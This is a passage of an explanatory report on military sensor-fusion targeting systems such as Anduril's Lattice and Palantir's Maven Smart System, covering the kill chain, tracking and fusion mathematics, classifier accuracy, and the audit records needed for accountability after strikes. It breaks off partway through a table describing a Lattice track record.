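# Lattice and sensor-fusion targeting: accountability from raw sensor data to the decision to strike

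## What sensor-fusion targeting systems are and what accountability asks of them

Sensor-fusion targeting systems are military software that combines readings from radars, cameras, radio receivers and databases into a single picture of the objects in an area, then helps people choose which of those objects to attack and with what weapon. Armed forces use them for tasks ranging from shooting down small drones near a base to managing strikes across a theatre of war. Two American examples are Lattice, made by the defence company Anduril Industries, and the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the US Department of Defense.

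Some of the steps between the first radar echo and the order to strike are automatic and others are human, and a mistake in any of them can kill the wrong people. Holding someone accountable for that mistake depends largely on whether an investigator can later tell the steps apart.

### The targeting sequence

American forces distinguish deliberate targeting, for targets scheduled in advance, from dynamic targeting, for targets that come up too late or too unexpectedly to be included in the plan. The U.S. Air Force doctrine document *ANNEX 3-60 TARGETING* warns against equating these categories with fixed and mobile targets. A building, for example, can become a dynamic target if its importance emerges only during the day's operations.

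The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) organises its joint doctrine on dynamic targeting around six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Lightning Press's *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* applies these steps, colloquially called the "kill chain", to drone defence. Their wording goes back to a 1996 speech in which, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the Air Force's chief of staff predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. The last two steps, the attack and the check on its effects, were added later.

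In an invented example, a small drone is flying towards an airfield. In the find step, a radar indicates that something is present. One such indication, from a sensor or from software that classifies images, is a *detection*. In the fix step, operators or software use other sensors to work out the object's position and try to establish what it is. In the track step, they follow it as it moves. A *track* is the continuing estimate of one object's position, motion and identity, built from successive detections, and *sensor fusion* combines several sensors' readings into such an estimate. In the target step, someone decides whether to attack, picks a weapon and checks the restrictions that apply. The attack follows, and then an assessment of its effects.

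When a radar and a camera each produce a track, *correlation* is the judgement that both tracks describe the same drone. Lattice stores any object of interest as an *entity*, a data record that may hold a track, a friendly unit or a zone on the map. A track's *disposition* is the label that marks it as friendly, neutral, suspicious, hostile or unknown. An *override* is a value that a user or connected service puts in place of the one the original source reported. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from and what users and software have done to it since. A wrong correlation in the fix step can carry through every later step without looking wrong to anyone.

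Positive identification is the point at which someone judges, to the level of certainty the rules require, that an object is what the force intends to attack. Its place in the targeting sequence varies. NATO (2022) lists a national reservation to its targeting doctrine from Italy, which puts positive identification in the fix step when the targeting is dynamic. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's methodology for estimating collateral damage, positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who makes the estimate, so the forecast of civilian harm usually starts from an identification that somebody else has already made.

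### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A *decision-support system* is software that informs or proposes a decision but, at least by design, leaves a person to make it. It typically produces a *recommendation*, which is a target, weapon or course of action that the software proposes or ranks. An autonomous weapon, as usually defined, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

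In practice, whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon can depend on its settings as much as on the product, even though the definitions are fairly clear. The same counter-drone software could propose an interceptor and wait for an operator to click, or fire by itself under conditions that a commander set that morning. In both arrangements, someone holds *engagement authority*, the power to order an attack. A named person may exercise it for each shot, or a commander may delegate it under set conditions. Requiring a click doesn't guarantee much thought, because operators are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A system designed as decision support can function as something closer to an autonomous weapon when its operator is tired.

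### Lattice and the Maven Smart System

Lattice is both a data network, through which sensors and weapons from different manufacturers exchange information, and a command layer, in which an operator views the resulting tracks and directs a response. Both functions were demonstrated at Falcon Peak 26.2, a counter-drone exercise that US Northern Command held in Arizona in September 2026. At least 20 vendors took part and had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data directly into Lattice, as Vincent (2026) reported in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*. The command's spokesperson stressed the need to tell friendly drones from unfriendly ones at a distance and to identify hobbyists' drones.

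Lattice also automates fire control, the aiming and releasing of a weapon, for drone defence. The main public source for this is its maker, Anduril. Announcing its selection for an Army programme, Anduril (2025) claimed that the system fuses sensor data, automates fire control and lets a single operator manage several threats at once. The company also said that in a seven-day trial Lattice integrated a previously undisclosed sensor and weapon within hours and achieved four kills in four live intercepts. Four intercepts on a test range are weak evidence of reliability, and they do not show how often the software would mislabel a friendly or civilian aircraft. Anduril also did not specify whether "automates fire control" means computing an aim point for a person to approve or includes releasing the weapon.

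The Maven Smart System operates on a larger scale, managing intelligence and targets across a theatre. The fullest public account of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper distinguishes the system from Project Maven, which news coverage often confuses with it. Project Maven is the Pentagon's AI programme, dating from 2017, and includes software that recognises objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the interface that draws on that software and many other feeds. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources. A user can go from a detected object to a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and then to the order to strike, without changing systems.

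Use of Maven has spread quickly. CSIS reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and extrapolates to roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense directed that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that by October the Marine Corps had opened it to every command, including the reserves. It also cites officials as saying they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war.

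CSIS holds that the platform speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement. The figures behind that view measure output. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had employed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. This is a large gain in productivity, but neither it nor a count of targets struck in Iran shows how many identifications were correct.

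### How the US Army adopted Lattice

The Army announced on 15 October 2025 that Anduril had won a competition for counter-drone fire control, which the Army ran with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology (Ames, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*, 2025). The notice mentioned neither Lattice nor a named programme. On 10 November, Anduril stated that the Army had selected it, with Lattice, for the Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver (IBCS-M), a programme to connect and control counter-drone systems. DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) attributed the news to the contractor, and Munoz, in *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme*, noted that the company disclosed neither the price nor the duration. The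 November date for Lattice therefore comes from the company, although its release included a supportive quotation from the Army's chief technology officer.

On 13 March 2026 the Army gave Anduril an enterprise contract, a single framework for ordering the company's commercial products that replaces more than 120 separate procurement actions. It runs for five years, with an option for five more. The contract has a ceiling of $20 billion, but the U.S. Army (2026) said explicitly that it had not committed that sum. The first order, worth $87 million, made Lattice the command system for the government's counter-drone task force, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026). *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses* (Scher, 2026), written for the task force, names federal agents as well as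 soldiers among the people who would share data through the new network. Some of the people acting on Lattice tracks will therefore be civilians working in the United States under domestic law.

The largest commitment is to Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the programme the Army is using to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes four layers: transport (the communications links), infrastructure, data and applications. The award, announced on 18 July 2025, paid a team led by Anduril $99.6 million over 11 months to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Lockheed Martin later led a parallel effort with the 25th Infantry Division.

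On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer for both divisions. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Lattice and Palantir's data-integration platform, Foundry, together provide an "edge-to-cloud data mesh". This means that the two products move and synchronise data between devices that units carry in the field and large remote servers. Raft, another company, supplies the registries that list available data and the tools that convert data between formats. The Army did not announce how Lattice and Foundry divide the work, which matters to anyone who later needs to know where a given record is stored. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reported that the order was placed under the March agreement, with no price given. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2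 common data layer baseline* suggests that the order in practice made Lattice the backbone of the programme beyond the one division that had tested it.

After a July exercise in the Mojave Desert, the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale, though in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) the commander of the 4th Infantry Division called it "functional but not optimized". On 30 September, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026), the Army awarded Anduril a five-year contract to extend the data layer to I Corps, the headquarters responsible for operations in the Pacific. The contract is initially worth $162.8 million and has a maximum value of $1.8 billion, according to Lawrence's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). Lawrence also noted that soldiers at the July exercise used new drones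 that were not then connected to NGC2, so the shared picture was incomplete. Anduril expects to cover I Corps by the end of 2027 but has no fixed plan for the divisions after that, according to Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps*.

Units that share a data layer may still use different systems. The Army has the lead contractor in each division tailor applications, algorithms and hardware to the unit's mission, and more than 60 companies contribute parts. Anduril also promises continuous software updates. Two units using "Lattice" in the same month may therefore be running different software on different inputs, and an investigator would need to know exactly which software and inputs each unit used.

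### Three questions of accountability

*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to someone able to judge it and impose consequences. It involves three questions: who must answer, to whom, and on what evidence.

Many parties could be held accountable for a strike, including the commander who held engagement authority, the operator who accepted a recommendation, the analyst who confirmed an identification, the official who approved the software for use, and the company that wrote it. Each answers to someone different. An operator answers to superiors and possibly a court-martial, a contractor to the office that manages its contract, and a government to other governments and sometimes to an international court.

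Four kinds of accountability can follow a strike, and they may reach different results. Criminal liability allows a court to punish an individual it has found guilty, which generally requires proof of a culpable state of mind. Command discipline lets a superior reprimand or remove someone who broke orders or neglected a duty, even if no crime took place. State responsibility obliges a country to answer for its forces' breaches of international law, whether or not a court convicts any soldier. Through institutional learning, an organisation tries to find out what went wrong and change its training, software or procedures, without necessarily blaming anyone.

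These differ in the evidence they need. Knowing that a database entry was out of date may be enough to correct the database, but a prosecutor would also have to show what the operator saw and understood. The basic source for either purpose is an *audit trail*, a protected, time-ordered record from which a later reviewer can reconstruct what the system and its users did. An internal Army memo of 2025 faulted the early NGC2 prototype because the service could not see what users were doing. A harder task is *input attribution*, estimating how much each input contributed to a given output. It matters because the quality of the information behind an attack is legally relevant, as is the result. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, argues that reasonable decisions about whether a target is a military objective, whether the attack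 is proportionate, and whether the attackers took effective precautions all require a fair evaluation of the supporting evidence, including the sources, data and methods behind it. If software did part of the assessment, that evaluation should cover its methods too.

### What outsiders can know

The public can learn a fair amount about what these products are designed to do. Anduril publishes documentation for developers, Palantir and the Pentagon have released video demonstrations, and the Army announces contracts, partners and the units that will receive equipment. Journalists attend exercises and interview the people involved.

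Less information is public about deployed systems. The Army's releases on the Lattice contracts give no error rates, confidence thresholds or rules for when the software may act without a person's approval. Even the CSIS account of Maven relies in part on unpublished Palantir documents, so readers cannot check the quotations against the originals. Much of the procedure around the software is also unavailable to the public. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual shared by the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force, has restricted distribution, and its appendices are on a classified network. An earlier Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction (2009) on no-strike lists and collateral damage was marked as limited-release and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, although the American Civil Liberties Union now hosts a copy.

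That leaves outsiders to work backwards from effects. In November 2026 Airwars, which records civilian casualties, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early military AI in Somalia. It reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI to US targeting, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. A rise in harm is a reason to ask for the records of individual strikes, but it cannot replace them, because the intensity of a campaign, the rules of engagement and the choice of targets can all change in the same years as the software.

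## How sensor readings are combined into a track

Before an operator sees a symbol on a map, software has inferred what it represents in several steps. The software detects objects, puts the detections on a common clock and map, matches them to existing tracks, and updates each track's position and identity. Most of the methods are decades old and explained in open textbooks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford textbook on robots and self-driving cars, covers all of these steps.

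Anduril's public material links Lattice to this kind of tracking and sensor fusion. *Principles*, an Anduril page for software developers, says the company's first Sentry surveillance towers ran computer vision and sensor fusion on the tower itself to triage suspected threats "independent of a human operator". Cushman, in *Anduril acquires Numerica's radar, C2 businesses*, reported a company statement that Anduril had bought Mimir, a product for tracking, track correlation and theatre-wide fusion, and would combine it with Lattice. Neither source names the algorithms. The standard methods indicate what such software has to do, but Lattice's own code may differ.

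### From signal to detection

A radar sends out pulses and measures the range and bearing of whatever reflects them, and sometimes how fast it is approaching. A camera records only an image, so a classifier, usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures, has to find the objects in it. The classifier typically outputs a box around each object, a label such as "truck", and a confidence score. Someone has to set a threshold score below which the software discards a detection. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but misses more real objects. Discarded detections never reach the fusion step, so weak evidence that a truck is an ambulance may be lost.

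Trackers often wait to start a track until a sensor has reported an object in, say, three of the last five frames, to keep false detections from becoming tracks. They also keep a track for a limited time after detections stop, moving it at its last estimated speed, in case the object has only passed behind a building. Gammelli and colleagues recommend increasing the track's stated uncertainty during such gaps. A symbol on the map can therefore represent an object that no sensor has detected for several seconds, and the operator may not notice unless the display makes this obvious.

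### Aligning time and place

Each sensor measures from its own position and in its own direction, so the software has to convert a range and an angle into a point on a shared map. To do this accurately, it needs to know exactly how the sensor is mounted on its mast or vehicle. If a camera's assumed heading is wrong by one milliradian (about 0.06 of a degree), an object a kilometre away shifts by a metre on the map. Heat, wear and software updates alter the alignment, which is why Gammelli and colleagues treat calibration as continuing work. A misaligned camera errs in the same direction every time, so averaging more of its readings won't remove the error.

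Timing causes similar trouble. Sensors report at different rates, and networks delay messages and deliver them out of order. The software should apply each reading to the time when the sensor took it, which may be well before the message arrived. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second covers 6 metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay that Gammelli and colleagues use in one of their examples. If a report relayed by another headquarters arrives five seconds late, software that treats it as current will place the vehicle 100 metres from where it is.

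The software usually handles late readings by keeping a short history. When a late reading arrives, the software inserts it at the time it was taken and recalculates everything since. This improves the estimate, but the recalculated position for 14:02:10 may differ from the one the operator's screen showed at that time. An investigator judging the operator's decision needs the position originally displayed.

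### Matching detections to tracks

The software must then work out which track, if any, each new detection belongs to, a step engineers call data association. *State Estimation* (2026) describes tracking many targets at once as probably the most complicated form of data association, and traces the problem to radar.

Most trackers begin with a distance test that allows for uncertainty. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance:

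m² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

Here z is the detection and ẑ is the reading the software predicted from the track. S is the covariance matrix of the difference between them, which shows how uncertain that difference is in each direction and how strongly errors in different directions are correlated. The signs ᵀ and ⁻¹ mean matrix transpose and inverse. For a single quantity, such as range, the formula reduces to the squared difference divided by its variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the truth and about 95% within two.

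Suppose a radar places a vehicle at 1,000 m, with a standard deviation of 20 m, and a camera then reports a vehicle at 1,030 m, with a standard deviation of 10 m. The variance of the difference is 20² + 10² = 500, so m², the squared difference divided by its variance, is 30² / 500 = 1.8. A common rule is to accept a match if m² is below the value that 99% of true matches would fall under, which is about 6.6 when comparing one quantity, as here, and 9.2 when comparing two. The camera report passes, but so would a report of a different vehicle at 1,050 m, with an m² of 5. On a busy road, the test rules out some candidates but often leaves more than one.

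Choosing the candidate with the smallest distance can also produce a wrong match. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) points out that the Mahalanobis distance is not optimal for matching when uncertainties are large. It measures differences relative to uncertainty, so a vague track makes every difference look small. For example, a detection might lie 20 m from a track with a standard deviation of 10 m, and 60 m from another with a standard deviation of 40 m. The squared Mahalanobis distances are 4 and 2.25, so the vague track is selected even though it is three times further away. Under a full likelihood calculation, which also penalises vagueness, the nearby track is about 1.7 times as likely to be the source.

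When several matches remain plausible, designers have three main options:

- *Global nearest neighbour* picks the set of pairings with the lowest total cost and commits to it. It is fast, but when two people cross paths it can swap their tracks.
- *Joint probabilistic data association* updates each track with a weighted mixture of all the plausible detections, and widens the uncertainty when they disagree.
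- *Multiple-hypothesis tracking* keeps several possible histories going and drops the unlikely ones as more detections arrive.

A swap is especially dangerous if an analyst has already labelled one of the tracks hostile, because the label is then attached to the wrong person or vehicle. Comparing appearance as well as position helps prevent this, and Gammelli and colleagues describe adding colour, texture or shape to the criteria for matching detections to tracks. The choice of method also affects what a reviewer can later reconstruct. If the software updates a track from a weighted mixture of detections, no single detection accounts for the new position. With multiple-hypothesis tracking, the reviewer would need the discarded histories to see how close the software came to a different answer.

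Standard performance scores can hide identity swaps. Multiple Object Tracking Accuracy, a widely used score, counts missed objects, false objects and identity swaps equally. It is one minus the total of these errors divided by the number of true objects across all frames. With 1,000 true objects, 50 misses and 20 false objects, a tracker scores 93.0%. One identity swap lowers that to 92.9%, whether it involved two parked cars or a militant and a farmer. Gammelli and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a separate score for identity.

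Correlation, the matching of whole tracks, uses the same kinds of distance test and carries the same risk of treating two nearby objects as one. Lattice stores the result in an entity's record.

### Estimating position

Once the software has matched two readings, it combines them by giving the more precise one more weight. For two independent readings of the same quantity, the inverse-variance formula is:

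x̂ = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The fused estimate x̂ combines two readings, z₁ and z₂, whose standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂. Each reading's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance. The standard deviation of the fused estimate is σ.

For the vehicle above, the radar's 1,000 m gets a weight of 1/400 and the camera's 1,030 m a weight of 1/100, four times as much. The fused estimate is 1,024 m, with a standard deviation of 8.9 m. This is more precise than either sensor's reading alone, which is the main reason for combining them.

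The formula works only if both readings come from the same vehicle. If the camera had reported the other vehicle, at 1,050 m, the software would combine the two readings into an estimate of 1,040 m and still give a standard deviation of 8.9 m, because the second equation doesn't use the readings. The operator would see a precise position on a stretch of road where neither vehicle is.

Tracking a moving object also requires predicting where it should be now. The Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking, does this with a model of motion and widens the uncertainty to allow for turns and changes of speed. It then combines the prediction with the new reading using the same weighting. Older readings therefore still influence the track, but less so as new ones arrive.

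### When one report counts twice

The formula assumes that the readings have independent errors, an assumption that is easy to break in a network. Suppose a command post receives the camera's report directly, then again from a partner unit that relays it under a new label. Software that treats the two copies as independent gives the camera twice its proper weight. The estimate moves from 1,024 m to about 1,027 m, and the standard deviation falls from 8.9 m to 6.7 m.

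The 3 m shift hardly matters, but the 2.2 m drop in stated uncertainty is unjustified because no sensor has made a new measurement. With five copies of the camera report, the stated standard deviation would be 4.4 m. A weapon or collateral damage check that relied on that figure would use a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

Estimates can share errors even when they are not exact copies. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which describes a group of drones tracking objects at sea, lists four causes of shared error: common starting assumptions, overlapping observations, the same model of motion, and relayed information. Engineers call shared error "correlation", a word they also use for matching tracks.

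Where the fusion happens affects the risk of counting a reading more than once. If every sensor sends its raw data to one computer, that computer can in principle count each reading once, but this takes a lot of bandwidth and creates a single point of failure. If each unit instead runs its own tracker and shares the resulting tracks, the network carries far less data, but the receiving unit may be unable to tell which readings two tracks have in common. Anduril says it moves processing to the edge of the network, close to the sensors, rather than centralising it on servers. That suits forces with unreliable communications, but it makes it more important to account for readings that tracks share.

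Gammelli and colleagues describe an exact solution for some networks. Each unit sends only what its new measurements added to a shared starting estimate, and the receiver adds up those contributions. The method works if the units agree on the starting estimate and their measurements are independent. A coalition of older and newer systems may not be able to guarantee either condition.

### Covariance intersection

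A more cautious method, *covariance intersection*, works without any knowledge of how much error two estimates share. For a single quantity the formulas are:

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

x̂ = σ² × (ω x₁/σ₁² + (1 − ω) x₂/σ₂²)

The two estimates are x₁ and x₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The weight ω (omega) lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually chooses it to minimize the resulting uncertainty. Because the weights ω and 1 − ω add up to one, copies of a report can't count as more evidence than one report. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, illustrates this with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent gives a variance of 0.5, which is wrong if they are copies, while covariance intersection gives 1.

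In the vehicle example, the software already holds the fused estimate of 1,024 m when the second copy of the camera report arrives. Covariance intersection keeps the more precise of the two, so the estimate correctly stays at 1,024 m, with a standard deviation of 8.9 m.

Covariance intersection loses precision when the second report contains new information. If a different camera had independently measured 1,030 m with the same precision, the correct combined estimate would have been 1,027 m with an uncertainty of 6.7 m, but covariance intersection would have discarded that improvement. If it had been used to combine the original radar reading with the first camera's, it would have ignored the radar and returned the camera's estimate of 1,030 m with an uncertainty of 10 m.

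Covariance intersection loses less accuracy when sensors are good at different things. Suppose a radar is accurate to 5 m in range but only to 50 m from side to side, and a camera has the reverse strengths. Fusing them as if their errors were independent gives about 5 m in both directions. Covariance intersection gives about 7 m in both, still much better than either sensor alone. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) describes the general trade-off as replacing an error that nobody can compute with a computable but overly pessimistic bound. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives an example in which that bound is very conservative.

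To recover some of the lost precision, one variant splits each track into a part with independent errors and a part with shared errors, and applies the cautious rule only to the shared part. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) objects that the independent part is impossible to identify in practice. In a military network, a reviewer or a program can also only separate shared from independent information if the messages record where the information came from.

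*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that covariance intersection's guarantee holds only if no input's uncertainty is understated. A track fails this condition if its sources were double-counted before it arrived. The method also can't correct a wrong match. The maritime drones apply it only after the estimates pass a test that they belong to the same object.

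Tracking software can detect overconfidence after the fact by logging the difference between each prediction and the next reading, scaled by the stated uncertainty. This is the same m² that the matching test uses. If large values keep appearing more often than expected, some uncertainty figure is too small, or a clock or sensor is misaligned. Gammelli and colleagues recommend monitoring this routinely. Monitoring can reveal a fault in a feed over hours or days, but one track followed for thirty seconds may produce too few readings to reveal it.

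### Estimating identity

Identity needs a different calculation, because "hostile" is a category and has no position to average. The usual approach starts with how likely the category was beforehand and updates it with each piece of evidence. For two possibilities, hostile or not, Bayes' rule takes a simple form in odds:

O = O₀ × L₁ × L₂

O₀ is the prior odds, the chance that the vehicle is hostile divided by the chance that it isn't, before the feeds report. L₁ and L₂ are the two feeds' likelihood ratios. Each is the chance that the feed would report "hostile" if the vehicle were hostile, divided by the chance that it would do so if the vehicle were not. O is the odds after both feeds report, and the probability that the vehicle is hostile is O / (1 + O). The formula follows from the general rule in Gammelli and colleagues, who multiply the prior by the likelihood of each measurement, provided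 that the sensors' errors are independent.

Suppose the prior chance that a track is hostile is 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9, and each of two feeds favours "hostile" by six to one. If the feeds are independent, the odds become 1/9 × 6 × 6, or 4 to 1, which is 80%. If both feeds repeat the same source, only one factor of six applies, so the odds are 6 to 9, which is 40%.

For example, if 100 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile, a feed that flags 60% of hostile vehicles and 10% of the others (a likelihood ratio of six to one) flags 60 hostile vehicles and 90 others. A second, independent feed with the same rates would also flag 36 of those 60 hostile vehicles and 9 of those 90 others, so 36 of the 45 vehicles flagged by both, or 80%, would be hostile. If the second feed merely repeats the first, it flags the same 150 vehicles. Software that treats it as independent would rate each of them as 80% likely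 to be hostile, although 90 of them are not.

This kind of error is much more serious than the 3 m shift in position, and harder to catch, because feeds with different names can share a source. An analyst's note, a database entry and a classifier's label may all come from one image. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures may both mistake a farm vehicle for a launcher. In such cases the errors overlap only partly, and the right answer in this example would usually lie between 40% and 80%. Covariance intersection in the form above can't help, because it requires a variance for each estimate and a label doesn't have one.

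The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1% instead of 10%, two independent six-to-one feeds give 27%. Someone has to choose that starting figure or the data it comes from, and reasonable analysts could disagree about how many of the vehicles on a given road are hostile. Users can't see this choice if the system shows only the final percentage.

### How accurate military classifiers are

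The calculation requires estimates of how often a classifier is right and how often it raises a false alarm. The few public figures for military classifiers are old. Project Maven's first algorithm analysed video from ScanEagle, a small drone, at an undisclosed location in the Middle East in December 2017. After a few days, it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time, according to a report by the news site Defense One, reposted on the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017). After a little over a week and several software updates, the figure was about 80%. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats the 80% figure but credits Defense One, so it isn't independent confirmation.

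According to press reports in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training images came largely from deserts, and the success rate dropped in other terrain. These figures are for software from 2024 or earlier, and later versions may be better or worse. The same programme scored 80% on one drone's video and about 60% in a broader test, so a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

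Some of the best-known demonstrations used easy targets. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* says that in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm had to find an inflatable tank in the open at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in commercial satellite images. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a test there in the summer of 2020 in which software picked out a decommissioned tank and soldiers confirmed the choice. Finding a tank in a field is a fair first test, but it provides little evidence that software can distinguish a pickup truck carrying a gun from one carrying a water pump.

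The corps also ran its own checks. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reported that its deputy commander gave Maven a grade of "C" at a conference in 2024. He described sessions every 90 days in which staff watched analysts agree or disagree when the software labeled an object a tank. He said the results had improved each time since 2020 but gave no numbers. If the analysts' judgment was the only standard, the sessions measured how often the software agreed with people who were wrong about one time in six in the tests that the press reported.

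More recent accounts give even less information about error. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a successful field test, held from 5 to 8 May 2025 near the same North Carolina base, now called Fort Bragg again, of a prototype called GAMBLER that finds and catalogues objects in video and still images. MilitarySpot's *Airborne Corps Successfully Tests New AI Tool* (2025) reproduced the announcement that July. It describes what the tool does but gives no rate of missed or false identifications. In April 2026 the software company Striveworks (2026) claimed that its models had kept their accuracy aboard several Navy vessels as sea conditions changed, because engineers could retrain them within hours, but it published no accuracy figure. Striveworks also claimed that models lose accuracy in service when nobody updates them. It has an interest in that claim because it sells retraining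 tools, but the drop in accuracy outside desert terrain is consistent with it.

The odds formula needs to know how often a classifier flags tanks and how often it flags other vehicles, so even a current figure of "60% correct" would not be enough. A classifier that flags 60% of tanks and 10% of other vehicles provides six-to-one evidence, which raises a 10% prior to 40%. If it flags 30% of other vehicles instead, the evidence is only two to one and the result is 18%. The public figures for Maven don't separate missed targets from false alarms, so an outsider can't calculate how much weight a Maven label deserved.

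### Neural networks that do the fusing

With explicit formulas, an engineer can explain exactly why the vehicle's estimated range is 1,024 m. The camera had a quarter of the radar's variance, so the formula gave its reading four times the weight. In learned fusion, a neural network does some or all of the combining, using weights learned from training examples.

The network can take in raw data from several sensors, or it can combine finished detections. For a single vehicle or robot, Gammelli and colleagues favour an approach between the two, in which each sensor has its own network that turns its data into *features*, lists of numbers that summarise patterns in the data. Software then places the features from all the sensors on one grid of the surrounding ground, called the "bird's-eye view", and a further network uses the grid to detect objects.

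Fusing sensor data before detection can preserve weak evidence. A blurred patch in an image and a faint radar return might each fall below the threshold for a detection, but together reveal a vehicle. A system that fuses only finished detections would discard both. Engineers can also hide one sensor's data at random during training so that the network still works when fog obscures the camera's view.

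Inspection becomes harder because the features usually have no meaning that a person can read, and the camera's influence may change with everything else in the scene, so there is no single weight to look up. Engineers often switch a sensor off to see what gets worse, but as Graf notes, they have to repeat this test for every configuration, and it shows a loss of accuracy but not which parts of the estimate the sensor supported.

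Double counting is also harder to find when a trained network combines the readings. With the inverse-variance formula, a reviewer can see that the reports are assumed to be independent, and can correct the sum once they know that two reports share a source. A trained network has no separate term for the reviewer to correct. It may have learned to discount two feeds that usually agree, but that would depend on its training data, and a new relay between two units could duplicate reports in a way that the data never included.

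Misalignment is another example. If a camera has slipped on its mount, a conventional tracker's predictions miss by more than expected, and the log records this. Gammelli and colleagues warn that when training data is mistimed, a network can learn to compensate for the misalignment instead of modelling the scene. Its output may then look normal until the misalignment changes.

A network's confidence scores need checking too, because they are often wrong. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the detections it scores at 90% are correct. Engineers can adjust the scores after training by comparing them with results on test examples the network has not seen. They can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Both methods can give too little warning when new terrain differs greatly from the test examples.

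Many designs therefore combine the two approaches. A network produces a position and an uncertainty, engineers adjust the uncertainty to match measured errors, and a Kalman filter treats the result like any other sensor reading. Anduril has described computer vision and sensor fusion as separate workloads on its first Sentry towers, which is consistent with this design but doesn't prove the towers used it. An investigator could follow the filter's arithmetic from the network's output onwards. To examine how the network reached that output, they would need to rerun the exact version of the network on the original sensor data.

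## How Lattice stores, merges and edits tracks

Anduril publishes documentation for developers who connect sensors, vehicles and software to Lattice. It describes the record Lattice keeps for each object, the rules for linking two records, and how a user changes a label. The current reference, *Get entity*, lists all the main parts of the record but only summarises them. The detailed fields and correlation rules come mostly from *Entity*, a 2025 reference page, so some details may have changed since.

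### What a track record contains

An entity is a collection of *components*, groups of fields that each describe one aspect of an object, such as its location or who reported it. According to the current version of Anduril's *Entities overview*, every entity needs a unique identifier, a flag showing that it is live, an expiry time, and the name of the integration (the software connection) that published it. A track also needs a position, a label marking it as a track, and the component that holds its disposition. Most other fields are optional, and Anduril tells developers to write software that handles missing components.

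In Lattice, a track can be anything detected that friendly forces do not directly control, including an airliner, a person or a bird. Lattice stores map zones, including engagement zones, as entities. According to Anduril's 2025 reference, an engagement zone allows for engaging an entity that comes within it. The reference does not specify whether a person must approve each engagement.

In an invented example, a surveillance tower outside an airbase detects a pickup truck at 14:02:10 and publishes a track. Its record might look like this:

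| Part of the record | What it holds | Value for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Position and velocity | A point on the access road, moving at 12 m/s |
| Location uncertainty | A covariance matrix, or an ellipse with a stated probability | Standard deviation of 20 m along the road and 5 m across it |
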